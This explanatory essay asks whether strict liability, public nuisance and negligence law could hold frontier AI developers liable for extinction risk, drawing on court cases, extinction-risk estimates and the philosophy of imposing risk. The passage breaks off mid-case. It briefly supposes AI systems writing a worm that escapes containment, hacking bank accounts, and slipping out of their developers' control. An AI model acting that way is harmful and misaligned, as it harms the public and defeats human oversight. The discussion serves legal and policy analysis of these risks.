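# Strict liability, public nuisance and reckless endangerment as models for AI extinction risk

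## How courts deal with people who expose others to danger

Courts in the United States and other common law countries use strict liability, public nuisance and reckless endangerment to deal with people who expose the public to danger without its consent. Typical cases involve explosives, polluted water and guns fired near crowds. Lawyers and campaigners now ask whether these laws also cover frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some researchers at those companies put extinction risk, the chance that an event kills every human, above 10%.

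Risk imposition is conduct that raises other people's chance of being harmed, whether or not harm follows. Most of it is lawful, and daily life depends on it. Drivers, for example, impose some risk on pedestrians. Courts usually don't intervene until someone is hurt, and then they ask whether the person responsible took reasonable care. Strict liability, public nuisance and reckless endangerment each depart from this pattern in a different way.

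### Tort and crime

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil, a law professor at Touro Law, gives everyday examples such as a car accident, a punch in the face, a scratched car and a doctor's malpractice. A crime is a wrong against the public, and in the US, legislatures define nearly all crimes by statute.

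| | Tort | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Usually the injured person; sometimes a public official, such as a state attorney general | A government prosecutor |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| What the court can order | Damages, an injunction | A fine, prison, probation |
| Who receives the money | The plaintiff | Usually the government |

Compensatory damages make good the plaintiff's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, and Weil notes that under US law a jury may award them only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a judge can fine or jail a defendant who disobeys. Courts cannot imprison a company, but they can fine it, and they can imprison executives who committed the offence themselves.

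A single event can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. If a drunk driver hits a cyclist, the state can prosecute the driver and the cyclist can sue for the hospital bills. If the driver gets home without hitting anyone, nobody has an injury to sue over, but the state can still prosecute because drunk driving is itself an offence.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the default rule in tort. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that everyone owes a general duty of care to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk. This duty does not depend on a contract, so someone who has never used a chatbot can sue the company that built it if the company's carelessness injured them.

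The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and caused an actual injury by doing so. The judge decides what the duty is, and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it. Juries hear evidence about earlier practice, expert opinion and industry standards. A company that broke a safety statute, or ignored precautions its competitors take, will usually struggle to convince a jury that it met its duty.

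In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for how much care is reasonable. A person must take a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L (B < PL). The case concerned a barge, the Anna C, that sank in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew had handled its mooring lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If an attendant had been aboard to notice the leak, the tugs nearby could have pumped the barge out and saved the flour, so Hand concluded that its owner should bear part of the loss.

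Suppose an attendant costs $200 a day. Without one, a barge has a 1 in 100 chance each day of an accident that would destroy $50,000 of property and that the attendant would prevent. The expected loss is $500 a day, so the owner must hire the attendant. In a sheltered harbour where the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to $50 and the owner may leave the barge unattended. If the attendant would prevent only some of the accidents, P should be the amount by which the attendant lowers the chance of one. Juries seldom see the formula, and most judges tell them to consider what a reasonable person would have done. It remains the clearest account of what negligence requires, and it shows that an activity can be quite dangerous without being negligent.

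### The missing precaution

The Anna C case was easy in one respect, because the precaution the owner had failed to take was obvious. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to identify such a precaution and show that it would have prevented the injury, not just prove that the activity was dangerous.

For many AI accidents, a plaintiff could name a precaution that the developer failed to take. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that writes a computer worm during testing, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They also imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, and a model that a company releases without checking whether criminals could misuse it. They think liability is plausible under existing law in each case. Better containment, more testing before release and safeguards against misuse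 are all precautions that a jury can understand.

A plaintiff may still be unable to prove causation. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose AI. Several companies may have adapted the model before it reached the thief. Courts also treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. States have disagreed about how this applies to gun manufacturers, so they may well disagree about AI too.

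Beyond these difficulties of evidence, a negligence claim faces a deeper problem when nobody knows what precaution would prevent the harm. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to get one (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was speaking personally, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). A developer that had adopted every safeguard known to the field could therefore lose control of a superintelligent system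 and still have a respectable defence to a negligence claim.

The developer could have waited. Weil argues that a developer whose new system carries a one in a million chance of human extinction ought to hold it back, perhaps for six months, until better tools exist for inspecting how models work. Hand's test supports the delay. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, uses a rough figure of $10 million per life, taken from US regulators. At that figure, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. Any delay that removed the risk and cost less than $80 billion would be justified. Tort awards put a lower value on a life, as Weil points out, but Hand's test would still support the delay at a much lower figure.

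In negligence cases, however, courts generally examine how a defendant carried on an activity, and seldom whether the defendant should have carried it on at all. A jury can compare a careless barge owner with a careful one, but it has no such comparison for a whole industry that is building something none of its members knows how to make safe. Weil would take the question away from both juries and regulators. If developers have to pay for the harm whether or not they were negligent, they have a reason to work out which precautions are worth taking, and they have most of the expertise.

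### Estimates of extinction risk

These legal questions matter in practice because the risk may not be negligible. Hubinger's post gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade, and Hubinger's job is to prevent that outcome.

Other estimates are less specific about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include outcomes that leave most people alive. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) instead gives Amodei's range of 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. A lawyer who cited that stronger claim in court would probably be corrected.

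Estimates from outside the companies tend to be lower. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Extinction would be one such catastrophe, so the median expert's estimate for extinction should be roughly no higher than these. Hubinger's estimate is for a worse event and a shorter period, yet it is at least twice the 5% figure for 2050.

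Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed AI researchers and concluded that they are mostly not concerned about an existential threat. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the extinction risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who produces such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Critics suspect AI companies of advertising their products' power before selling shares.

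A court would have to treat any of these numbers as opinion, with rival experts on each side. Weil thinks a jury would consider how much risk the people who trained and deployed this particular system should have thought it posed at the time, which is a narrower question than the global odds of extinction. A company's own words are better evidence on that question than a survey. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the passage at length. US law requires companies to disclose the risks to an investment, and their lawyers include even unlikely ones, so the passage is weak evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is, but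 much better evidence that the company foresaw it.

### Remedies before and after harm

Courts award damages after an injury, but the prospect of paying them can prevent injuries by giving a company a reason to avoid causing harm. Economists explain this in terms of externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The price a developer and its customer agree on leaves out the danger to everyone else, and the prospect of a lawsuit makes the developer take that danger into account. This works only to the extent that the company believes someone will sue and that it will have to pay.

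Other remedies do not require that anyone has been harmed. A judge can grant an injunction against a threatened injury if the plaintiff shows that the threat is serious and imminent enough. A legislature can make the dangerous conduct a crime, so that the offender is guilty even if no accident happens. It can also set safety rules or require a licence. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard tort as a useful but subsidiary tool, and would choose such regulation over tort if they could have only one. Weil wants any new rules to leave tort claims in place because he doubts that the government can yet specify what makes an AI system safe.

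Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies only after harm has occurred. These activities are so dangerous, even when done carefully, that the operator pays for the harm regardless of fault. The plaintiff must have been injured but need not identify a precaution the operator failed to take. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as health or safety. A court can act before or after an injury by ordering the defendant to stop or to remove the danger, which lawyers call abatement. Reckless endangerment requires no injury. It is complete as soon as someone consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk and so puts others in danger of death or serious injury.

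### No surviving plaintiff and no solvent defendant

Damages require a plaintiff and a court, and extinction would leave neither. After an ordinary fatal accident, the victim's family or estate brings the claim, but after extinction nobody would be left to do so. Weil extends the point to disasters that some people survive but that leave the legal system unable to function.

A defendant's money runs out well before that. A defendant who cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and once the damages exceed its assets and insurance, a larger disaster costs it nothing more. In Weil's example, an accident kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the company, and most of the victims' families would collect little. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing, which Nolan quotes, that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole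 insurance industry, can cover.

Weil argues that the prospect of dying along with everyone else does not deter developers enough, because people do not weigh their own deaths as heavily as the deaths of eight billion others and the loss of all future generations. A founder may risk death for the chance of a fortune, but everyone else would be exposed to the same risk without having agreed to it.

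An AI disaster short of extinction would leave people able to sue. The median expert in LEAP's survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. At the lower end of that range, a lawsuit could proceed normally, because survivors or relatives could bring it and the company could pay.

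## Whether exposing people to a risk without consent wrongs them

Nobody could sue after human extinction, so any complaint against the people who risk it has to be about the risk itself, before anyone has been harmed. Philosophers and legal theorists have argued for decades about whether exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if it hasn't harmed them, mostly using examples in which one person risks another's life.

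A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, gives one such example. Someone points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at an unsuspecting diner and pulls the trigger, but the gun does not fire. Suppose the shooter then leaves and the diner never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk imposition, because the danger passes without causing an injury. Nearly everyone agrees that the shooter acted wrongly, but they disagree about whether the shooter wronged the uninjured diner.

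If the shooter merely behaved badly, the state may punish the shooter, but the diner has no more reason to complain than anyone else. But if the shooter wronged the diner, the diner had a right, even before anyone knew how the shot would turn out, to insist that the shooter stop.

### The argument for a wrong without an injury

The argument that the shooter wronged the diner has four steps:

1. The shooter has a duty not to pull the trigger.
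2. The shooter owes this duty to the diner in particular. The diner could release the shooter from it by agreeing to play, and a passer-by could not.
3. The position of the bullet is a matter of luck. The shooter breaks the duty by pulling the trigger, whatever happens next.
4. Anyone who breaks a duty owed to a person wrongs that person, so the shooter wronged the diner.

This applies to AI only if training a system that might kill everyone is like pulling the trigger in the relevant ways. A critic has to show that AI developers expose other people to a serious chance of death without their consent and without a good enough reason.

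Some theorists deny that exposing people to a risk wrongs them if no harm results. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, defends the maxim "No harm, no foul". For Hurd, someone who shoots and misses is culpable, and criminal law may punish that culpability, but the shooter has wronged nobody. Tort law exists to correct wrongs, so it has nothing to correct in such a case. This view would leave extinction risk to prosecutors and regulators. John Oberdiek, a law professor, thinks instead that a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian has wronged the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian felt no fear.

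### Risk as a harm

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that danger is itself a kind of injury, which would make the diner's complaint easier to explain. People want to be out of danger, and on many accounts of well-being a person's life goes worse when it contains something they did not want, such as a friend's betrayal, even if they never learn of it. On this view, the shooter made the diner worse off by taking aim and pulling the trigger, even though the chamber was empty.

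The legal philosopher Stephen Perry disagrees with Finkelstein. In *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, he observes that people can want almost anything, so some may prefer a risky situation to a safe one. Finkelstein's defenders can accept this and say that the risk doesn't harm those people. An objection in Perry's earlier work is harder to answer. He argues that people want to avoid danger because they want to avoid injury, so their interest in safety serves a more basic interest in life and health, and the shooter did not damage the diner's life or health.

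Perry allows that the diner may still have had rights. If someone promises you a pirouette and secretly fails to perform it, they violate your right to the performance, even though you lose nothing. A person could likewise have a right against certain risks even if those risks are not harms.

Finkelstein's view also makes it difficult to add the harm of a risk to the harm that results from it. Suppose someone exposes Ann to a 50% chance of an electric shock and Bob to a 25% chance of the same shock, and both receive it. If risk is a harm, Ann has suffered more harm than Bob because she faced the greater risk. Most people would say that they have suffered equally. Finkelstein replies that the harm of the actual shock absorbs the harm of the risk. But if the shock counts as 100 units of harm, and the risks alone as 50 for Ann and 25 for Bob, then the shock itself adds 50 units for Ann and 75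 for Bob, and it is hard to see why the same shock should harm Bob more.

Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs* defends a version of Finkelstein's position but acknowledges that most writers reject it. Courts mostly reject it too. *Negligence Without Harm*, by Adar and Perry (2023; a different Perry), reports that judges and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, and quotes Finkelstein's own statement that tort offers no damages "if no one has been harmed".

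Unlike the diner, the public has heard about the risk from AI. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) distinguishes the claim that risk is harmful in itself from the claim that it has harmful consequences. Fear is one such consequence, and people who lie awake worrying about AI do suffer. But fear cannot be the main complaint, because a developer would then wrong people less by keeping the danger secret.

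### Lost safe options

Oberdiek explains the diner's complaint through autonomy, a person's control over the course of their own life. Suppose someone hides traps in a wood. A walker who misses them all goes home unhurt, but the traps still made parts of the wood unsafe to walk in. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone takes away safe options in the same way, whether or not they notice.

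This works less well for the diner. As the Jotwell reviewer points out, the diner has every option back once the hammer has fallen on an empty chamber. A comment on the review describes someone sitting in a chair. A gun pointed at the chair removes only the option of staying still, while a device that kills the sitter at the slightest movement removes every other option. Oberdiek's account implies that the device is much worse, but the gun is far more dangerous to someone who was planning to stay in the chair.

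Oberdiek's account fits lasting dangers better than momentary ones, and AI risk could last for decades. But extinction would ruin every plan, so the risk of it makes having children, saving for retirement and planting an orchard all a little more likely to fail, without making one option less safe than another. This is a real loss of security, but it seems to matter mainly because people might die.

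The shooter may still have wronged the diner even though these theories fail. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022), denies that risk is a harm but allows that imposing it can still be wrong. The diner may simply have a claim that nobody should risk the diner's life without a good enough reason, whether or not the diner is hurt. Whether the shooter wronged the diner would then depend mainly on what counts as a good enough reason.

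### The problem of ordinary risks

If everyone had a right against every risk, hardly anyone could do anything. Philosophers call this the Paralysis Problem. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* uses the example of making toast, which carries perhaps a one in billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Driving to work is far more dangerous. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* discusses two possible solutions. The right could cover only risks above some threshold, or it could cover all risks but allow people to override it, provided they compensate those they expose.

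A threshold on the probability of harm would permit making toast and forbid Russian roulette, but it would also permit a safer version of the game. Suppose a shooter picks one revolver at random from a million, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a diner. The chance of killing the diner is tiny, but pulling the trigger still seems wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a reason in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Russian roulette produces nothing of value and plays no important part in ordinary life, so people lose little if the law forbids it. Training an AI model may produce a great deal of value, which gives its defenders an argument that the shooter lacks, though they still have to show that the value is large enough to justify the risk.

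If the more worried forecasters are right, AI risk is not an ordinary risk. Traffic kills roughly one American in 8,500 each year. A 1% chance of extinction spread evenly over 25 years would give each person a one in 2,500 chance of dying each year, more than three times the risk from traffic. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion over the same period, the risk would be closer to that of using a toaster.

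The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished whether someone may act from what they may bring about. Zimmerman's *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) recounts an example from her *Imposing Risks*, in which Thomson turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. In later work she doubted that people have a general right against risk.

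Thomson's distinction explains how someone who behaved reasonably could still owe a neighbour's family something after a real accident. It does less to excuse AI developers, because they have been warning about the danger themselves, whereas someone who turns on a working stove has no reason to expect a death.

### Fletcher's reciprocal risks

The law professor George Fletcher argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people must accept the risks they all impose on one another. If two careful drivers collide, neither owes the other anything, because each endangered the other to about the same degree. But someone who imposes a greater risk than they face in return must pay for the injuries it causes, unless they have an excuse. Fletcher bases this on a right to roughly equal security.

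A pilot flying over a house endangers the people inside, who do nothing to endanger the pilot, so the airline must pay for damage on the ground even if it took every care. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other, so after a mid-air collision the injured side has to prove negligence. Similarly, neighbours who keep household pets expose one another to comparable risks, but someone who keeps a wild animal exposes the neighbours to a risk they don't impose in return. Fletcher bases this distinction on fairness, while the economic case for strict liability is based on incentives.

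For Fletcher, a risk is reciprocal when the people exposed to it impose a comparable risk in return. The public imposes no such risk on AI developers, so the extinction risk they create is not reciprocal, even though they would die along with everyone else. Similarly, an airline owes compensation to people hurt on the ground in a crash, even though the pilot usually dies too. Rival developers, however, expose one another to roughly equal danger, so under Fletcher's theory they would have no claims against one another if all of them had taken care.

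Hurd objects that nobody can compare risks in this way without first sorting them into kinds, and that any sorting is arbitrary. A neighbour who owns only goldfish imposes less risk than a pit bull's owner if we compare only pets, but may not if we also count the neighbour's pond that could flood, tractor that could roll and child with a boomerang. Fletcher raised the problem himself, asking how to weigh a car against a bicycle, or baseball in the street against hunting in the woods. The objection has force in close cases, but extinction risk is not one of them, because nothing an ordinary person does endangers an AI company's staff to a similar degree, however one sorts the risks.

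Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling reason why reciprocity should matter, and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from it. Avoidability counts heavily against AI developers, because they could stop training larger models, while a farmer in Kenya has nowhere safer to move. The benefits are harder to assess, since customers and patients may gain from AI as well as shareholders.

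Even if Fletcher is right, his theory offers little protection from extinction. He treats compensation as a substitute for equal security, and says that an unequal risk does not by itself entitle anyone to an injunction or justify criminal penalties. He accepts that society may need some people to bear more risk than others, provided they are compensated if it injures them, but compensation would be impossible after extinction.

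### Asking first and paying afterwards

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described the choice between consent and compensation in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you have must first get your agreement, at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they can take or damage it without asking, but must then pay an amount set by a court or another public body. A developer who wants your house for a shopping centre has to persuade you to sell, while a government that wants it for a road can usually take it and pay the market value.

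Most accident law consists of liability rules, which let people act without consent but make them pay for the harm they cause. Calabresi and Melamed thought this made sense for driving, because a driver cannot find every pedestrian he might endanger next year and buy each one's permission, and a single pedestrian who refused could keep the car off the road. Theft violates a property rule, which requires the owner's consent. They argued that if a thief only had to pay for what the police found, anyone could turn that property rule into a liability rule by stealing, so the criminal law punishes thieves as well as making them pay.

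Nozick asked why the law should not allow people to do anything to each other as long as they compensate their victims in full. His main answer was that some acts frighten people even when they expect to be compensated. If you knew that a stranger might break your arm next month and then pay you generously, you would still dread it. So would many people whose arms were never broken, and they would receive nothing. Nozick thought a society could forbid acts that spread this kind of fear. He was more willing to allow acts that don't, provided victims were compensated, when getting everyone's consent beforehand would cost too much. He also held that when a society bans someone from an ordinary activity because it is risky in their case, as when it bans a person with epilepsy from driving, it owes that person something for the disadvantage.

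An AI developer could not easily use this part of Nozick's theory. Training a frontier model is not an ordinary activity that everyone else gets to do, and the fear it causes already extends well beyond the people it has injured. The larger difficulty is that nobody could pay or be paid after extinction. A liability rule lets someone act without consent because they will pay if things go wrong, so a developer cannot justify risking extinction without consent by promising to pay later.

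Extinction risk differs from the risks of driving because extinction would leave no families to compensate. The law allows driving even though pedestrians who are killed cannot receive compensation themselves, but their families do receive it.

A better objection is that developers could pay people for the risk in advance, while they are still alive. Hurd thinks Fletcher's logic leads to this, since it treats the unequal risk itself as the grievance. Hurd counts this against Fletcher because tort law does not tax risks. By contrast, Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends the philosopher David McCarthy's theory, which would make people liable for imposing a risk of harm. The sums are manageable only for small risks. At $10 million per life, developers would owe $10 a person for a one in a million chance of death. For a 1% chance, they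 would owe $100,000 a person, or $800 trillion for the whole world, which is several times what the world economy produces in a year.

### The reply from expected benefits

Developers might answer that they already compensate everyone through better medicine, cheaper goods and protection from other disasters. Suppose AI would spare each person a 3% chance of an early death over the next 20 years, and building it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Everyone's chance of survival would then rise by about two percentage points. People accept the risks of traffic for much the same reason. Another Jotwell review, of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*, suggests that condemning risks so often may be too strict when they are reciprocal and many people share the benefits. The review also notes that a pedestrian who never drives is more vulnerable than a driver.

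This is the best reply available to the developers, but it compares building AI now with never building it, and they could also build it later. If five more years of safety research preserved 2.5 percentage points of the medical gain and cut the extinction risk to 0.1%, waiting would improve everyone's odds by about 2.4 percentage points, more than rushing would. The developers would have to show that the benefits justify the extra risk of going faster.

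People's interests also conflict in ways that an average doesn't show. A patient with two years to live might sensibly accept a 1% risk of extinction for a chance at a cure, while a healthy ten-year-old has much more to lose. In other settings, a benefit does not replace consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably help.

### Häggström's taxi

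In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström then asks what entitles Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to release GPT-5 without asking the eight billion people it might endanger.

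Häggström lists three differences between the cases: nobody has a reliable figure for the AI risk, the possible gains and losses from AI are both vastly larger, and the taxi driver at least asked. He thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. He is right about the third difference. The driver would also die in the crash, but no passenger would accept that as a justification for the risk.

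The difference in stakes is less one-sided than Häggström suggests. Five minutes is so little to gain for a 1% chance of death that you can refuse without any calculation, but you would have to weigh the risk against a cure for cancer. The comparison also leaves out the probability of catastrophe, and someone who puts it at one in a billion will find the taxi a poor analogy. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, higher than most outside forecasters do, and he would make developers prove that the risk is small before they release anything.

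The example does not show what level of risk is acceptable. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers.

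Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, and humanity survived. That is some evidence that the risk was low, but it does not show that OpenAI was entitled to take it, just as the diner's survival does not excuse the shooter.

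Developers often say that a rival would go ahead if they stopped. Häggström accepts that this partly explains what they do, but not that it excuses them. Fletcher excuses people who act under compulsion, such as a cab driver who leaps from his moving cab to escape a gunman, but the threat of losing market share is not much like a gunman's threat. Fletcher also excuses people who could not have known of the danger, but a company that has described the danger to investors would find it hard to use that excuse.

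Despite the taxi example, Häggström thinks developers need collective consent rather than permission from each person. Giving everyone a veto would stop almost every large engineering project, since somebody would always refuse. He wants consent to come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A voter who lost such an election would have to accept the risk, whereas each passenger in the taxi could refuse the jump.

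## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Häggström would let voters decide whether to accept a danger. Courts in England since 1868, and later in the United States, have instead applied strict liability to some dangerous activities. Strict liability lets people carry on the activity without anyone's consent but makes them pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

### The flooded mine

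The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (House of Lords, 1868). Two mill owners hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Five old mine shafts, filled with soil and rubbish, lay beneath the site and led through disused passages to a nearby coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working. As the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts and flooded Fletcher's mine. The mill owners did not know about the shafts and had not been careless, though their engineer and contractor had.

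The law professor Gerald Boston explains in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) that Fletcher's claim did not fit the existing law. The mill owners had not been negligent. The water reached the mine too indirectly for a trespass, and judges then understood a nuisance as something offensive to the senses or a recurring harm. Fletcher lost in the first court but won on appeal. Mr Justice Blackburn wrote that anyone who collects something on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He compared the escaped water to cattle straying into a neighbour's corn. The owner could avoid liability if the victim was to blame, and perhaps if the cause was an act of God.

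The House of Lords agreed. Lord Cairns confined the rule to a "non-natural use" of land, so Fletcher would have had no claim if groundwater had collected naturally and drained into the mine. Lord Cranworth added that the person who brought the danger onto the land is responsible "however careful he may have been".

American judges took longer to accept the rule. In the 1870s the courts of New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it, apparently because they thought it covered anything that escaped from anyone's control. By the 1930s, about half the states had adopted it or a similar rule.

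### The Restatement tests

In 1938 the American Law Institute included a version of the rule in its first Restatement, an influential but non-binding summary of US common law. An activity was "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not a matter of common usage. The examples were blasting, storing explosives, drilling for oil and flying, since even a well-built aeroplane could crash into someone's house.

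William Prosser, who drafted the next version, thought this test neglected location. Dynamite threatens far fewer people when stored in a desert than in a city. Prosser first made an unsuitable location a requirement, but his advisers objected that nuclear fission is dangerous anywhere. Nobody could write a definition that covered both atomic energy and, in Prosser's words, "a water tank in the wrong place". The drafters settled for a list of factors, which Prosser disliked because it was so indefinite. They also replaced "ultrahazardous" with "abnormally dangerous", although Illinois jury instructions still use the older term.

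Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints the six factors in section 520 of the Restatement (Second), published in 1977, and the shorter test in section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010.

| Factor in the Restatement (Second) | Place in the Restatement (Third) |
|---|---|
| (a) The activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings | Part of the first requirement: a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm |
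| (b) The harm is likely to be great | Part of the first requirement |
| (c) Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Part of the first requirement: the risk stays highly significant even when everyone involved takes reasonable care |
| (d) The extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage | The second requirement: the activity is not one of common usage |
| (e) The activity is inappropriate to the place | Dropped |
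| (f) The extent to which the dangers outweigh the activity's value to the community | Dropped |

Under the older test, a judge weighs all six factors, and a strong showing on some can make up for a weak one on others. Under the newer test, the plaintiff must meet both requirements. Location still matters in practice because it affects how many people are at risk. Dropping factor (f) matters more, because under the newer test a defendant can't argue that the activity is too valuable for strict liability. Many state courts still use the six factors, however, so defendants can still make that argument in much of the country.

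### Blasting and who pays for it

Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. On November 27, 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. Spano sued them for wrecking the garage, and the owner of a car inside sued as well. Neither tried to prove that the contractors had been careless, although an 1893 New York precedent required such proof when, as here, a blast shook a building without throwing debris at it. The judges in 1893 had worried that a stricter rule would stop landowners from blasting and so hold back the growth of towns.

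New York's highest court overruled that precedent in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), which Open Casebook reprints. Chief Judge Fuld wrote that the question was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage", the contractor or an innocent neighbour, since nobody had asked the court to stop the blasting. The court held the contractor liable because blasting is risky however carefully it is done.

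Strict liability makes contractors pay for the damage their blasting causes, but does not forbid blasting. Suppose a contractor can demolish a building with explosives for $100,000 or with a wrecking ball for $103,000, and even careful blasting causes an average of $5,000 of damage to the neighbours. If the neighbours bear that loss, the contractor will use explosives. Under strict liability the contractor bears it, which raises the average cost of using explosives to $105,000 and makes the wrecking ball cheaper. But if the wrecking ball cost $120,000, the contractor would still use explosives and pay for the damage.

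The first Restatement assumes that the activities it covers are worth the risk. It says that if an activity's benefits do not justify its dangers, carrying it on is negligent in itself, and the victim does not need strict liability. Prosser likewise described a dangerous enterprise as one that has to "pay its way".

### How much of an activity to allow

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, the economist and law professor Steven Shavell (2018) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Negligence law controls how careful people are, at least where a court can tell what care they took, but it does little to limit how much they do, because careful people don't pay for the accidents they still cause.

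Shavell gives the example of a driver who spends $50 worth of effort on proper care during each trip. Each trip still causes an average of $70 of harm to other people, so its full cost is $120. The driver is considering four trips, which he values at $200, $150, $110 and $80. Under negligence law each trip costs him only $50, so he makes all four. Under strict liability each costs him $120, so he makes only the first two. The other two trips would have brought benefits of $190 at a cost of $240, so society is $50 better off without them.

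A court could in theory reach the same result by declaring the last two trips negligent, but it would have to know what each trip was worth to the driver. Under strict liability it only needs to know how much harm the driver caused. The driver already knows what each trip is worth and can weigh that against the expected liability.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never notice. A construction firm might replace an ageing crane if it had to pay for every crane accident. Under negligence law it might keep the old crane, knowing that an injured person would struggle to prove that the firm should have replaced it.

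Strict liability can weaken potential victims' incentive to protect themselves. A pedestrian who expects compensation for every injury has less financial reason to avoid busy roads or wear reflective clothing. Shavell accepts this but doubts that it matters much when the danger is death or serious injury, which people try to avoid whatever the law is. People who live near a blasting site can do little to protect themselves except stay away, whereas the firm chooses the explosives, the timing and the crew. The argument is weaker when the main danger is to property, and it depends on whoever causes the harm being able to pay for it.

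### The leaking tank car

Judge Richard Posner used an earlier version of Shavell's argument to refuse strict liability in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, had shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic, flammable liquid used to make plastics and fibres, by railway tank car from Louisiana, bound for New Jersey. In January 1979, workers at a railway yard just south of Chicago saw the liquid gushing from the car. The authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours, and the state ordered the railway that ran the yard to clean up the spill. The cleanup cost about $981,000, and the railway sued Cyanamid for the money. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable.

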